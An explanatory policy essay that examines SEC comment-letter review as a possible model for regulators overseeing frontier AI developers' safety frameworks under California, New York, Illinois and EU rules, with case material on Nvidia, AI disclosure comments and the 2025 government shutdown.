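# Regulator comment without a veto: SEC filing review as a model for overseeing AI safety frameworks

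## Safety frameworks and the regulators who may read them

Regulator comment without a veto is a form of oversight in which an official body may question a document and recommend changes, but may not approve the document or block what it describes. A long-running American example is the review of company filings at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff read what companies tell investors, write to the companies with questions and later publish the letters. The same treatment might suit AI safety frameworks, in which companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier developers) set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from those models. Three American states and the European Union have written such frameworks into their rules, but they differ a good deal on whether an official may ask a developer if its framework is good enough.

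### What a framework contains

Developers began writing safety frameworks voluntarily, and legislators largely adopted the existing practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI. All nine called on developers to write a framework, assess and mitigate the risks of their models, and publish the framework, sometimes with redactions.

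Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that the developer will put a particular safeguard in place if a model has a particular dangerous capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included one such promise in the 2025 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It applied to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For such a model, Anthropic promised stronger barriers against misuse and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. In May 2025 the company applied both safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold, though it had not established that it had.

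Even a short passage like this leaves an informed reader asking how much help is "significant", which tests would show it, and how determined a thief the security measures should be able to stop. These are questions about adequacy, meaning whether the promise would protect anyone if the company kept it. Compliance is only a matter of whether the company did what it promised. A regulator can have strong powers over compliance but none over adequacy, which is roughly the position in the American states.

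### What the law requires

The three state laws share most of their text. Each applies in full to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers cases where a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

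The states also share a list of ten subjects that every framework must address. Several concern the conditional promises: how the developer sets and tests its thresholds, what it does when a model meets one, and how it considers the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it widely inside the company. Others cover outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance and the triggers for revising the framework. Developers must also explain how they use national and international standards, and how they manage risks from using their models internally.

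The table gives the starting dates and maximum penalties. The state dates come from the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the European fine from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| Law | Framework duty begins | Where the framework goes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developer's website | $1 million per violation |
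| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developer's website | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | Developer's website | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

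#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the three. It requires a large developer to post its framework online, review it at least once a year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. No state agency receives the framework. The Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery, and usually quarterly summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The agency must review the incident reports but has no duty to read frameworks. Its staff may write to a developer about a framework, but the developer doesn't have to reply.

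The state Attorney General enforces the law and may sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, therefore describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding. The Attorney General's power is real but mostly limited to compliance, and SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects. A framework that left out the security of model weights would not comply, but one with an absurdly high danger threshold probably would, if the developer described the threshold honestly and followed it faithfully. Developers also have an incentive to make vague promises, because the Attorney General can enforce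 precise ones more easily.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out laws of this kind, describes the design as trusting companies to devise their own risk practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims, including claims about how well the practices work. For frameworks, this seems to overstate the government's power to verify. An Attorney General who doubts that a safeguard works can sue, but has no routine way to ask about it. Developers can also remove material from the public text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they cut, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

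California legislators had earlier considered something closer to official review. An April 2024 version of *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certification reports and release summarized findings. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, published by the New York State Senate as bill S. 8828, follows California's law closely but requires more detail, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects. It also creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to administer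 the law at the developers' expense.

The statute requires this office to review the incident reports that developers submit. The office also receives summaries of internal-use risk assessments, but has no express duty to review them. The statute's references to assessing developers concern charging each its share of the office's costs, and no provision directs the office to judge a framework. Some descriptions nevertheless make it sound like a reviewer of frameworks. The law firm Davis Polk wrote that it will review risk assessments and incident reports, and the bill's sponsor, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, listed "assess fees, and publish an annual report on AI safety" among its tasks.

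The office has a firmer duty to report annually. From 1 January 2028, it must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, any recommended changes to the law, and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The last category is broad enough to include general observations about weak frameworks, provided the office discloses no trade secrets or security details. The law does not expressly require the office to publish the report, though the office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements.

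No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file one. One of the named contacts must be responsible for receiving the office's inquiries about the law. The office could therefore send that person questions about a developer's framework, but the law doesn't require the developer to answer them.

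The office could fill part of the gap itself. It may use its rulemaking power to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and the legislature gave "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" as an example. If the office required developers to send it their frameworks, the Attorney General's penalties for failing to transmit a required document would presumably apply. A rule requiring developers to answer staff questions in writing would stretch the power further, and a developer might well contest it.

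#### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the third state law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of published documents and whatever else the audit reasonably requires, although the developer can insist on precautions such as reading on its premises or a ban on taking notes.

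The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, recommends improvements to its compliance processes and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish the report, with redactions, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. This gives Illinois officials an expert account of how the framework works in practice, but the account covers only compliance. An auditor could find that a developer tested for its chosen threshold exactly as promised, yet have no mandate to say that the threshold was too high. As in New York, the agency has a named contact for inquiries. The Attorney General can seek penalties if a developer fails to obtain an audit or to follow its framework.

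A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would cross this line. Licensed private verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, probably including much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

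#### The European Union

European law differs because it regulates results as well as documents. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and mitigate the systemic risks those models pose, and the regulator judges whether their measures are adequate. The Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signatories commit to writing a safety framework and giving the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, access to an unredacted copy. A company may decline to sign, as Meta did, but Kodama and Chen point out that it must then demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. They add that the Commission expects such a company to explain how its measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and that the company may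 face more requests for information.

The AI Office ordinarily works through what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with developers since 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" that the Office would continue and, if anything, intensify after its formal powers began on 2 August 2026. Those powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

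The EU AI Office has considerable powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as a sequence. The Office can first demand documents and information. If those prove insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may extend to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply or add safeguards and, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before seeking access or requiring measures, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

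Christoph worries that early dialogues might yield only vague assurances, and that developers would then conclude that the Office wants to avoid a confrontation. Any regulator that prefers asking to ordering runs this risk. In Europe, at least, a developer that gives a poor answer knows that the same office can fine it or take its model off the market.

### Between publication and approval

Comment without a veto falls between publication alone and prior approval. With publication alone, as in California, the developer posts its framework. Researchers, journalists and competitors may criticise a threshold, but no official has the job of asking about it. Under prior approval, the developer must wait for an official to say yes. The licensing of powerful models, which CSIS notes OpenAI openly advocated in 2023, would have worked this way.

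A regulator with comment but no veto must read the framework and may ask whether it is adequate. It can tell a developer that a threshold looks too high or a test too easy, and can recommend a change, but the developer may keep its text and release its model anyway. Because its technical judgement is not binding, the regulator need not be certain before it raises a doubt.

The definition allows a backstop, meaning a binding power, such as a fine or a court order, that stands behind the non-binding comment, as long as its use does not depend on the reviewer's opinion of the framework. It therefore permits penalties for lying to the reviewer or refusing to answer, but not a power to keep a model off the market because the reviewer finds its safeguards too weak. By this test, the European dialogues resemble comment in their daily conduct, but the AI Office has something close to a veto in reserve,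 even though developers need no permission before release. The SEC fits the definition best when its staff review the annual and quarterly reports of publicly traded companies, because no sale of securities has to wait for that review.

Nobody appears to have proposed the SEC's comment process, by name, as a way of reviewing AI safety frameworks, though a passing suggestion may well appear in a consultation response or law review footnote. There are American proposals for official review without a veto, including a blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026, but there seems to be no detailed plan to borrow the SEC's method. Judging whether that method would transfer requires first understanding what SEC staff do.

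## How SEC staff review a filing

Reviewers in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance read two broad kinds of filing. Periodic reports are the annual and quarterly reports of companies that have already registered their securities. Transactional filings concern a particular deal, such as the registration statement a company must file to describe its shares before selling them to the public. The review of periodic reports is closer to comment without a veto, so an annual report is the better example here.

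### Which reports staff choose

When a company files its annual report on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, one of the division's industry offices takes charge of it. The division has nine of these offices, including ones for technology, finance, life sciences and crypto assets, according to the SEC's *Division of Corporation Finance* page, updated on 9 July 2026. The SEC's public guide, *Filing Review Process* (2019), also gives nine, but some other counts are out of date: *The SEC Filing Review Process*, by the accounting firm PwC, gives seven, and an older version of the SEC's guide gives twelve. Each office has lawyers and accountants who know its industries, which PwC suggests may explain why companies in the same business sometimes receive very similar comments at about the same time.

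The offices do not review every report every year. Section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, requires the SEC to review each reporting company at least once every three years. The division takes this to mean one review in any three consecutive government fiscal years, which run from October to September. If staff reviewed a company in October 2022, at the start of fiscal 2023, they could wait until September 2026, almost four years later, to review it again.

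Staff may also review a company sooner than they have to. Section 408 gives them six factors to consider:

- a material restatement of the company's financial results
- a share price much more volatile than those of other companies
- a very large market value
- for an emerging company, a disparity in the ratio of its share price to its earnings
- operations that significantly affect an important sector of the economy
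- anything else the SEC considers relevant

The SEC keeps its more detailed criteria secret to protect the integrity of the process, since a company that knew them could presumably write its report to avoid attention. But secrecy also makes the choices hard to check, even from inside the agency. In *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025), the SEC Office of Inspector General found that only one of the nine offices consistently recorded why it had chosen companies for these extra reviews. The division's internal guidance on the six factors had been in draft since May 2017 and covered only market value. The division had not settled, for example, how much volatility counted as significant.

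The inspector general nevertheless concluded that the division selected filings by risk and had met its three-year review requirement. The division agreed to improve its records and guidance. Over fiscal 2023 and 2024, staff completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports, from a population of more than 7,400 companies. They also screened 9,531 transactional filings and reviewed 3,352 of them, a little over a third.

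### How much they read

A review can have one of three scopes. In a full review, staff examine the entire filing. In a financial statement review, they examine the accounts and the related text, especially management's discussion and analysis, where executives explain the year's results. In a targeted review, they examine only one or more specific items.

An annual report under review gets at least a financial statement review, in which accountants check the latest accounts and related disclosures, along with later quarterly and current reports, against accounting standards and disclosure rules. Full reviews are uncommon. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the offices for life sciences and for energy and transportation completed no full reviews of annual reports in fiscal 2023 or 2024. The SEC can therefore meet its three-year duty without anyone there reading a company's whole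 description of its business or its risks, where many claims about AI appear.

The inspector general also found that staff had documented their choice of scope in only about 40% of 43 annual report reviews sampled. One office had written guidance that let its examiners match the depth of a review to the company's characteristics, but the other offices had not adopted it.

An examiner reads the filing first. The older SEC text describes much of the work as reading from a potential investor's point of view and asking the questions an investor might ask. Examiners also look beyond the filing. PwC lists public sources such as company websites, press releases and calls with analysts, and non-public ones such as whistleblower tips and inspection reports on auditors. Ideagen, which maintains a database of the comment letters, finds in its *2026 Comment letters report* (2026) that staff increasingly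 use earnings calls and investor presentations too. A company may have to explain why what it told investors on a call differs from its annual report.

According to the older SEC text, a second person reads the filing and the examiner's proposed comments in nearly all cases, partly to keep comments consistent across companies. The practice seems to have continued after the reorganisations, since the current guide still mentions a staff member who approves each comment, and the inspector general's auditors checked whether these second readings had taken place.

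Staff then decide whether to send the company a comment letter. They consider whether more information would be material to understanding the company's circumstances and would materially affect an investment decision. Staff reviewed about 3,400 companies' annual reports in fiscal 2024, and only about a quarter of those reviews led to a comment letter, according to *On the Radar*, a summary of trends by the accounting firm Deloitte.

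### What a comment can ask

Staff can make four kinds of request. They may ask the company to:

- send them supplemental information, so that they can understand what it has already disclosed
- revise something in a document it has filed
- add something to a document it has filed
- provide additional or different disclosure in a future filing

A request for an explanation may lead to no change in what investors read, if the answer satisfies the staff. When the staff instead ask for a change in future filings, the company doesn't have to amend a report it has already published.

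Staff base their comments on existing disclosure rules and accounting standards, and often cite the specific provision. EY's *Highlights of trends in 2025 SEC staff comment letters* (2025), another accounting firm's survey, reproduces several examples, including one in which staff asked a company to explain how much prices, volumes and new products had each contributed to changes in its revenue. They cited Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must write in their filings. Item 303 requires a company to give the reasons for material changes in its results in quantitative and qualitative terms. Staff were telling the company that it might not have fully met a duty it already had. The company could answer that it had met the duty, that the rule did not apply to its case, or that the amounts were too small to matter.

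AI is a harder case because the SEC has no disclosure rules specific to it. Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026), a law firm's practice note, explains that staff rely instead on the general principles that companies must disclose what is material and must not mislead investors. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins defended this approach in December 2025, arguing in remarks quoted by Donohue (2026), a securities lawyer, that the existing rules already let companies tell investors how AI affects their results, risks and business model. Under these broad principles, staff can question a wide range of claims about AI, provided an investor would care about the answer. They would find it much harder to raise a danger to the public that posed no material risk to the company.

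The division limits its review to whether a company's disclosure is adequate. It does not evaluate the merits of any transaction or decide whether an investment is appropriate for any investor. If a company plans to spend all its cash on a reckless venture and clearly describes the plan and its risks, staff have no grounds to object to the venture.

This makes SEC review narrower than regulator comment without a veto has to be. Staff who reviewed a safety framework the way the SEC reviews filings could ask how the developer chose a danger threshold and what evidence supported it. They would need a broader remit than the SEC's reviewers have before they could tell the developer that the threshold was too high.

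### From the first letter to the last

A comment letter gives the names and phone numbers of the staff involved and usually asks for a written reply within 10 business days. EY says companies often need more time and staff typically grant it. A company that finds a comment unclear can call the examiner, though staff will not settle a comment by phone. EY advises companies not to assume from a first letter that staff have decided the disclosure must change. Staff often only need more facts, and many comments are resolved once the company supplies them.

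If the company agrees to change a future report, both EY and PwC recommend including the proposed wording in the reply. Staff may not accept a promise to revise without the wording. If the reply includes it, staff can say whether it answers their concern before the company publishes it, which may save another round of letters a year later.

Most exchanges are short. Deloitte's *1.4 Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review* found that staff sent an average of 1.4 letters per review in review years 2019 to 2023, and more than 90% of reviews ended after one or two letters. Reviews took an average of 48 days from the first letter to the closing one over the five years, and 54 days in 2023. EY counted letters by topic and found that, for the main topics of comment in the year to June 2025, staff needed an average of 1.2 letters per company to resolve their concerns on each topic.

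Reviews have probably slowed since. Ideagen reports that the average exchange in 2025 was the longest in ten years, and attributes this to more complex issues and wider disagreements between companies and staff. The government shutdown that autumn, which interrupted reviews, may also have contributed.

When a company files to sell shares for the first time, staff aim to send their first comments within 30 days. In January 2026 they were still taking longer, according to *Quick Takes from SRI 2026* (2026), conference notes by the law firm Goodwin. The firm attributed the delay to the number of new filings and the backlog from the shutdown. If a registration statement is badly deficient, staff may decline to review it in detail and send a letter saying so.

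A company that disagrees with a comment, or with staff's view of its reply, can ask staff to reconsider at any point in the review. The SEC requires no formal procedure. The company would normally talk to the examiner first and then to the person who approved the comment. If that fails, it takes the request to the chief of the industry office, and it may involve the division's senior officials, including its director, at any stage. For questions about applying accounting principles, it can also go to the Commission's Office of the Chief Accountant, which is separate from the division. All of these people work for the SEC, so the company does not get an independent review.

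When the company has resolved every comment on an annual report, the division sends a letter confirming that its review is complete. For a registration statement, the company instead asks the SEC to declare it effective, which the SEC must do before the company can sell the securities. The SEC posts the letters and replies on EDGAR at least 20 business days after the review ends.

A closing letter does not certify that a filing is accurate, and the SEC says that the company and others who prepared the filing remain responsible for complete and accurate disclosure. EY warns companies not to take staff's silence on an accounting decision as agreement, because staff may question it later.

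### A question for Nvidia

National Law Review's *SEC Comment Letters Are Still Telling Even as Volume Falls* (2026) describes a July 2025 exchange with the AI chipmaker Nvidia that shows how specific the staff's questions can be. The letters concerned Nvidia's accounts rather than its claims about AI, but staff use the same method for both.

Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge for inventory of its H20 chip. Like many companies, it published some figures calculated outside standard accounting rules alongside the official ones, and it had left the charge out of these versions of its profit margin and earnings per share. Leaving out a large cost makes a company look more profitable, so SEC guidance tells companies not to exclude "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses" from such figures.

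On 22 July, staff asked Nvidia to explain the nature of the charge and why it was not a normal cost of doing business. They also asked whether Nvidia could sell the chips to other customers or put them to another use. If it could, the charge would look more like an ordinary cost of holding inventory.

Nvidia replied on 31 July, within the usual 10 business days, and argued that the charge was unique and unprecedented. The company had designed the H20 for the Chinese market under earlier US export controls, and in April 2025 the US government had imposed an indefinite licence requirement on exports of the chip. Nvidia added that the H20 had minimal use outside China because demand had moved to a newer generation of chips.

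National Law Review mentions no change to Nvidia's wording as a result. The letters became public in January 2026, so staff had closed the review by then, and Nvidia's explanation may well have satisfied them. Even without a change in wording, an exchange like this lets investors read the company's reasons for a choice that its report presented only as a number.

It also shows how much staff depend on what a company tells them. Nvidia later reported about $650 million in revenue from selling H20 chips to a customer outside China, which let it release $180 million of the inventory reserve. The sale fell in a quarter that ended on 27 July, four days before Nvidia's reply. National Law Review did not think the sale fundamentally undermined Nvidia's argument, and the amount released was only 4% of the original charge. But the sale was directly relevant to the staff's question, and staff had no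 practical way to test the H20 market themselves.

### Questions about AI claims

Staff have asked companies that advertise their use of AI the same sort of question. *SEC Comment Letter Trend*, by Mogilevich, Ho and Bee of the law firm Orrick, collects 92 comments on AI disclosures that staff sent to 56 companies between 2021 and October 2024. It omits the companies' names and groups the comments by subject, with some comments falling under more than one.

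| Subject of the comment | Share of the 92 comments |
|---|---|
| How the company uses AI, and the risks | 61% |
| Claims without a stated basis | about 30% |
| What the company means by AI and related terms | 17% |
| Whether the AI is material to the business | about 10% |
| Other matters, such as data, outside suppliers and testing | 34% |

Many of the questions are blunt. Staff asked one company to explain why its software was "properly characterized as AI or machine learning, rather than as an algorithm". Another wrote that its software did not rely on large historical data sets, but said in the next sentence that its algorithms combined live data with historical information. Staff asked it to reconcile the two statements. A third company expected to become a leader in conversational AI, and staff asked whose belief this was and what supported it.

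In some comments, staff come close to dictating the new text. One company had listed AI products or services in a proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before a vote. Staff asked it to clarify, "if true", that it did not yet provide them and that they were only areas of research or aspirations. The company could comply by adding one sentence. Staff suspected that the list described plans, but by writing "if true" they left the company to state the facts.

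The staff comments most relevant to safety frameworks are about testing. Staff asked one company how it had developed and validated its machine learning algorithms, how often it repeated the validation and how long the model had been on the market. A reviewer of a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities would want to know much the same things, but SEC staff were asking on behalf of investors, who needed to know whether the product worked as the company claimed.

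## Why companies answer comments that do not bind them

A comment letter is a request, and SEC staff cannot order a company to reply. Companies answer anyway, but how much choice they have depends on the filing. A company that wants to sell new shares needs the staff's cooperation to do so on time, while one whose annual report is under review has no immediate need for it and so has less reason to reply.

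### The gate in front of an offering

On paper, the Securities Act of 1933 gives SEC staff no power to approve an offering. Under section 8 of the Act (reproduced by FindLaw), a registration statement takes effect on the twentieth day after the company files it, unless the SEC steps in. A company could begin selling shares within three weeks, even if no one at the SEC had read the statement.

Companies routinely give up this right by adding a "delaying amendment", a short passage at the bottom of the cover page. Under Rule 473, which LegalFix's *Delaying amendments* covers, a statement with this passage counts as filed on whatever later date will keep it from taking effect, so the 20 days never run out. The delay ends when the company files a new amendment that starts the 20-day period, or when the SEC sets an effective date.

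Companies have practical reasons to include the passage that stops a registration statement from taking effect automatically after 20 days. Any amendment normally restarts the 20 days, and a company going public usually amends its statement several times. It also wants to set the share price at the last moment, but Rule 430A ordinarily lets a company leave out the price only if the SEC declares the statement effective. Davis Polk's *IPOs and other public offerings during the government shutdown* (2025) adds that if a company dropped the passage before staff had finished their review, the SEC might respond with a stop order, which suspends the registration.

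When the company is ready to sell, it asks the SEC to "accelerate" the effective date. Staff decide these requests under authority delegated by the Commission, which runs the SEC. Rule 461, in the eCFR's *Acceleration of effective date*, sets a general policy of granting them as soon as possible after the company has filed "appropriate amendments, if any". The SEC may refuse in certain listed situations, such as when the prospectus is unreadable or the SEC is currently investigating the company. Unresolved staff comments are not on the list, but staff judge whether the amendments are appropriate, and the SEC tells companies in its guide to request effectiveness once they have resolved all comments. Staff can therefore hold up an offering until the company resolves their comments, even though the comments are not binding.

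The SEC's formal powers are slower and harder to use. It can issue an order refusing effectiveness if a registration statement looks materially incomplete or inaccurate on its face, but it must give notice within ten days of the filing and offer a hearing. It can issue a stop order at any time if it finds a material falsehood or omission, again after notice and the offer of a hearing. While considering a stop order, it may demand the company's papers and question people under oath, and a company's refusal to cooperate is grounds for the order. In *Jones*, a 1936 case discussed in *Columbia General Investment Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the Supreme Court concluded that notice of a stop-order hearing was enough to keep a registration from taking effect. Staff rarely need these powers because they can get the same delay without a hearing by declining to accelerate the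 registration's effective date.

Staff can also use that power to influence more than disclosure. In 2012 the private equity firm Carlyle planned to go public with a clause that would have sent investors' claims to private arbitration. Although Carlyle had disclosed the clause, staff told the firm that they did not expect to accelerate its registration statement with the clause in it, and Carlyle took it out. In a September 2025 policy statement, printed alongside *Commission's Rules of Practice* (2025), the Commission said that arbitration clauses would no longer affect acceleration and that staff would consider only whether the company had disclosed them adequately.

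This part of the precedent is close to a veto. If an AI developer had to settle a reviewer's comments on its safety framework before releasing a model, the reviewer could block the release by keeping a comment open, even if the comments were advisory by statute.

SEC staff mostly cannot hold up the largest companies' registration statements. Olshan's *SEC Updates Guidance for Issuers to Launch their IPOs* (2025) notes that "well-known seasoned issuers", broadly the biggest established companies, can file registration statements that take effect at once. In 2026 the SEC proposed extending automatic registration to more listed companies, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Any leverage staff have over companies like these must come from something other than the power to delay registration.

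### The weaker levers behind an annual report

An annual report does not need a declaration of effectiveness. The company's shares keep trading during the review, and staff cannot suspend the report while they wait for an answer. Staff have five other sources of leverage, though some are much weaker than they look.

One reason companies answer is that some must disclose unresolved comments. Item 1B of Form 10-K, the standard annual report, applies to larger listed companies and well-known seasoned issuers. If staff sent written comments at least 180 days before the end of the company's financial year and those comments are still open when it files, the company must describe the substance of any it considers material. It may also include its own position. In 2020 the SEC narrowed one of the categories covered, which released more small companies from this duty. The average review takes 48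 days, according to Deloitte, so 180 days leaves plenty of time to resolve comments. The duty therefore matters mainly to a company that is considering leaving comments unresolved for most of a year.

Staff can also refer a matter to the SEC's Division of Enforcement, which investigates possible violations and brings cases. For years, staff reminded companies in comment letters that the enforcement lawyers had access to everything companies told the reviewers. Refusing to adopt a staff suggestion is not a violation, but a reply that reveals improper accounting might point to one, and knowingly making a material false statement to federal officials is a crime. The prospect of referral therefore gives companies much more reason to answer truthfully than to agree with the staff.

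Liability to investors works in a similar way. The SEC used to require companies to acknowledge in writing that they could not use staff comments as a defence. When it dropped the requirement in 2016, it reminded companies that they were responsible for their disclosures "notwithstanding any review, comments, action or absence of action by the staff", as Olshan quotes it. A company can satisfy the staff and still lose a lawsuit, but if it ignores a well-founded comment, it may find it harder to convince a court that it made an honest mistake, because the letter is evidence that the staff had warned it.

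This incentive would carry over to California fairly easily. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a reviewer told a developer in a letter that its published test results did not support its claim that a model was safe. If the developer repeated the claim without checking it, it would have more trouble relying on the exemption. The letter would do nothing, however, about a threshold that was too high but honestly described.

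Many companies also answer comments because they will need the staff's cooperation later. Staff commonly decline to accelerate a new registration statement while their comments on the company's annual report remain open, because the new statement often incorporates the report. A company that expects to raise money therefore has a good reason to resolve the comments first. AI developers would have no equivalent reason to answer a reviewer's comments unless the reviewer controlled something they needed later.

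The last reason companies answer is that the letters become public. Day (2023), in *Understanding the SEC Comment Letter Process*, a guide from the law firm Perkins Coie, warns companies not to write anything in a reply that they would not want the world to know. Long disputes and poor answers can also reflect badly on them.

Companies can contest a comment, but Day thinks it is often prudent to concede minor points that they can "painlessly" put into practice, which avoids further letters and saves their credibility for bigger disputes. This may explain much of the cooperation. Adding a sentence to next year's report is so easy that even weak pressure is enough. But a regulator commenting on a safety framework might ask for a lower danger threshold, and accepting it could delay a valuable model by months, so we shouldn't expect the same pressure to work as well.

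### The shutdown of autumn 2025

The effects of these levers are hard to separate because they usually act together. But the most powerful one disappeared for six weeks in 2025, when the US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November and the SEC had no staff available to review or accelerate ordinary registration statements. Companies could still delete the delaying amendment and wait 20 days for their statements to take effect. On 9 October, staff removed one of the main obstacles to this route by letting companies that used it leave the final price out of their statements.

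In *Taking the Plunge*, Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee (2025), of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, searched filings made on the two standard registration forms, S-1 and F-1, between 1 October and 6 November. They found 132 filings in which companies chose automatic effectiveness.

| Type of filing | Number |
|---|---|
| Resale of shares by existing holders | 51 |
| Further offerings by public companies | 10 |
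| Traditional initial public offerings (IPOs) | 30 |
| Direct listings | 2 |
| IPOs of shell companies formed to buy a business | 20 |
| Equity lines and other unusual transactions | 19 |

The vast majority of S-1 and F-1 filings kept the delaying amendment. Staff later said that companies filed more than 900 registration statements during the shutdown (Morrison, 2025, *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements*). That total may include other forms and covers a longer period than the Cleary count, so 132 out of 900 is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most companies preferred to wait.

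The companies that went ahead had generally been through much of the review already. About 73% of the 132 filings were amendments to earlier statements, and Wang and colleagues found that the IPOs and direct listings tended to come from companies that had made significant progress with staff before the shutdown. The resales and further offerings came mostly from smaller public companies whose filings were less likely to be selected for review anyway.

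The biotech company MapLight was the first to use the route for an IPO, according to IFR's *Eight US IPOs poised to break through government shutdown* (2025). It had filed on 6 October, before the pricing guidance changed, so it had to fix its price, $17 a share, almost three weeks in advance. Navan, a travel software company, filed on 10 October with a price range and raised $923.1 million, according to Dunshee's *Another First* (2025). Unilever instead postponed the spin-off of its Magnum ice cream business, citing the halt in SEC reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's 'Make IPOs Great Again' Plan Hits Shutdown Stumbling Block* (2025). Renaissance Capital's *October IPO Market Update* (2025) counted 22 IPOs in October, close to the ten-year average of 21, but they raised only $3.2 billion, compared with an average of $5.3 billion.

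Companies answered comments partly because other institutions required it. The stock exchange Nasdaq said it generally would not list a company through an IPO unless the company had substantially completed the comment process before the government shutdown. The company also had to accept any open comments in a way that clearly addressed them. *Nasdaq Government Shutdown Guidance* (2025) quotes the exchange's reasoning that SEC review had long been part of how the markets ensured that registration statements were accurate. Nasdaq would also consider whether the company's lawyers and auditors were willing to vouch that the company had addressed the comments.

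Banks and advisers were cautious too. On 27 October, Davis Polk knew of no team working on an IPO that was comfortable launching with many open comments or without SEC review. The firm doubted that auditors would consent in such cases. It also warned that staff might return during the 20 days and issue comments while the company was presenting the offering to investors. Even after the shares were sold, staff could ask for changes, and lawyers for disappointed investors might use those changes against the company.

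Navan's shares had fallen well below the $25 offering price by December, and investors sued. Their class action alleges that the registration statement was materially false or misleading, according to *Navan, Inc*, from the plaintiffs' law firm Glancy Law. These are allegations, and they don't show that staff would have caught a problem. But companies and their banks were worried because automatic effectiveness gave them no protection from liability, and the suit illustrates that risk.

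The shutdown is good evidence that SEC comments influence companies even when staff cannot hold up an offering, but weaker evidence that companies obey comments for their own sake. Companies knew the staff would come back, so many could wait. The SEC's leaders had also publicly endorsed the automatic route, so using it did not defy the agency. In the shorter 2018–19 shutdown, when staff were away for 34 days, Wang and colleagues identified only 23 filings that chose automatic effectiveness, and to their knowledge none took effect. Lynn (2025) recalls in *Government Shutdown Blues* that many companies put the delaying amendment back once the SEC reopened.

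Much of the pressure to answer SEC comments came from exchanges, auditors and banks, which had spent decades treating a finished review as a condition of doing business. This makes the model harder to apply to AI, because no comparable group yet waits for a government reviewer to finish with a safety framework. Insurers or large customers might one day do so, but a new reviewer could not count on it.

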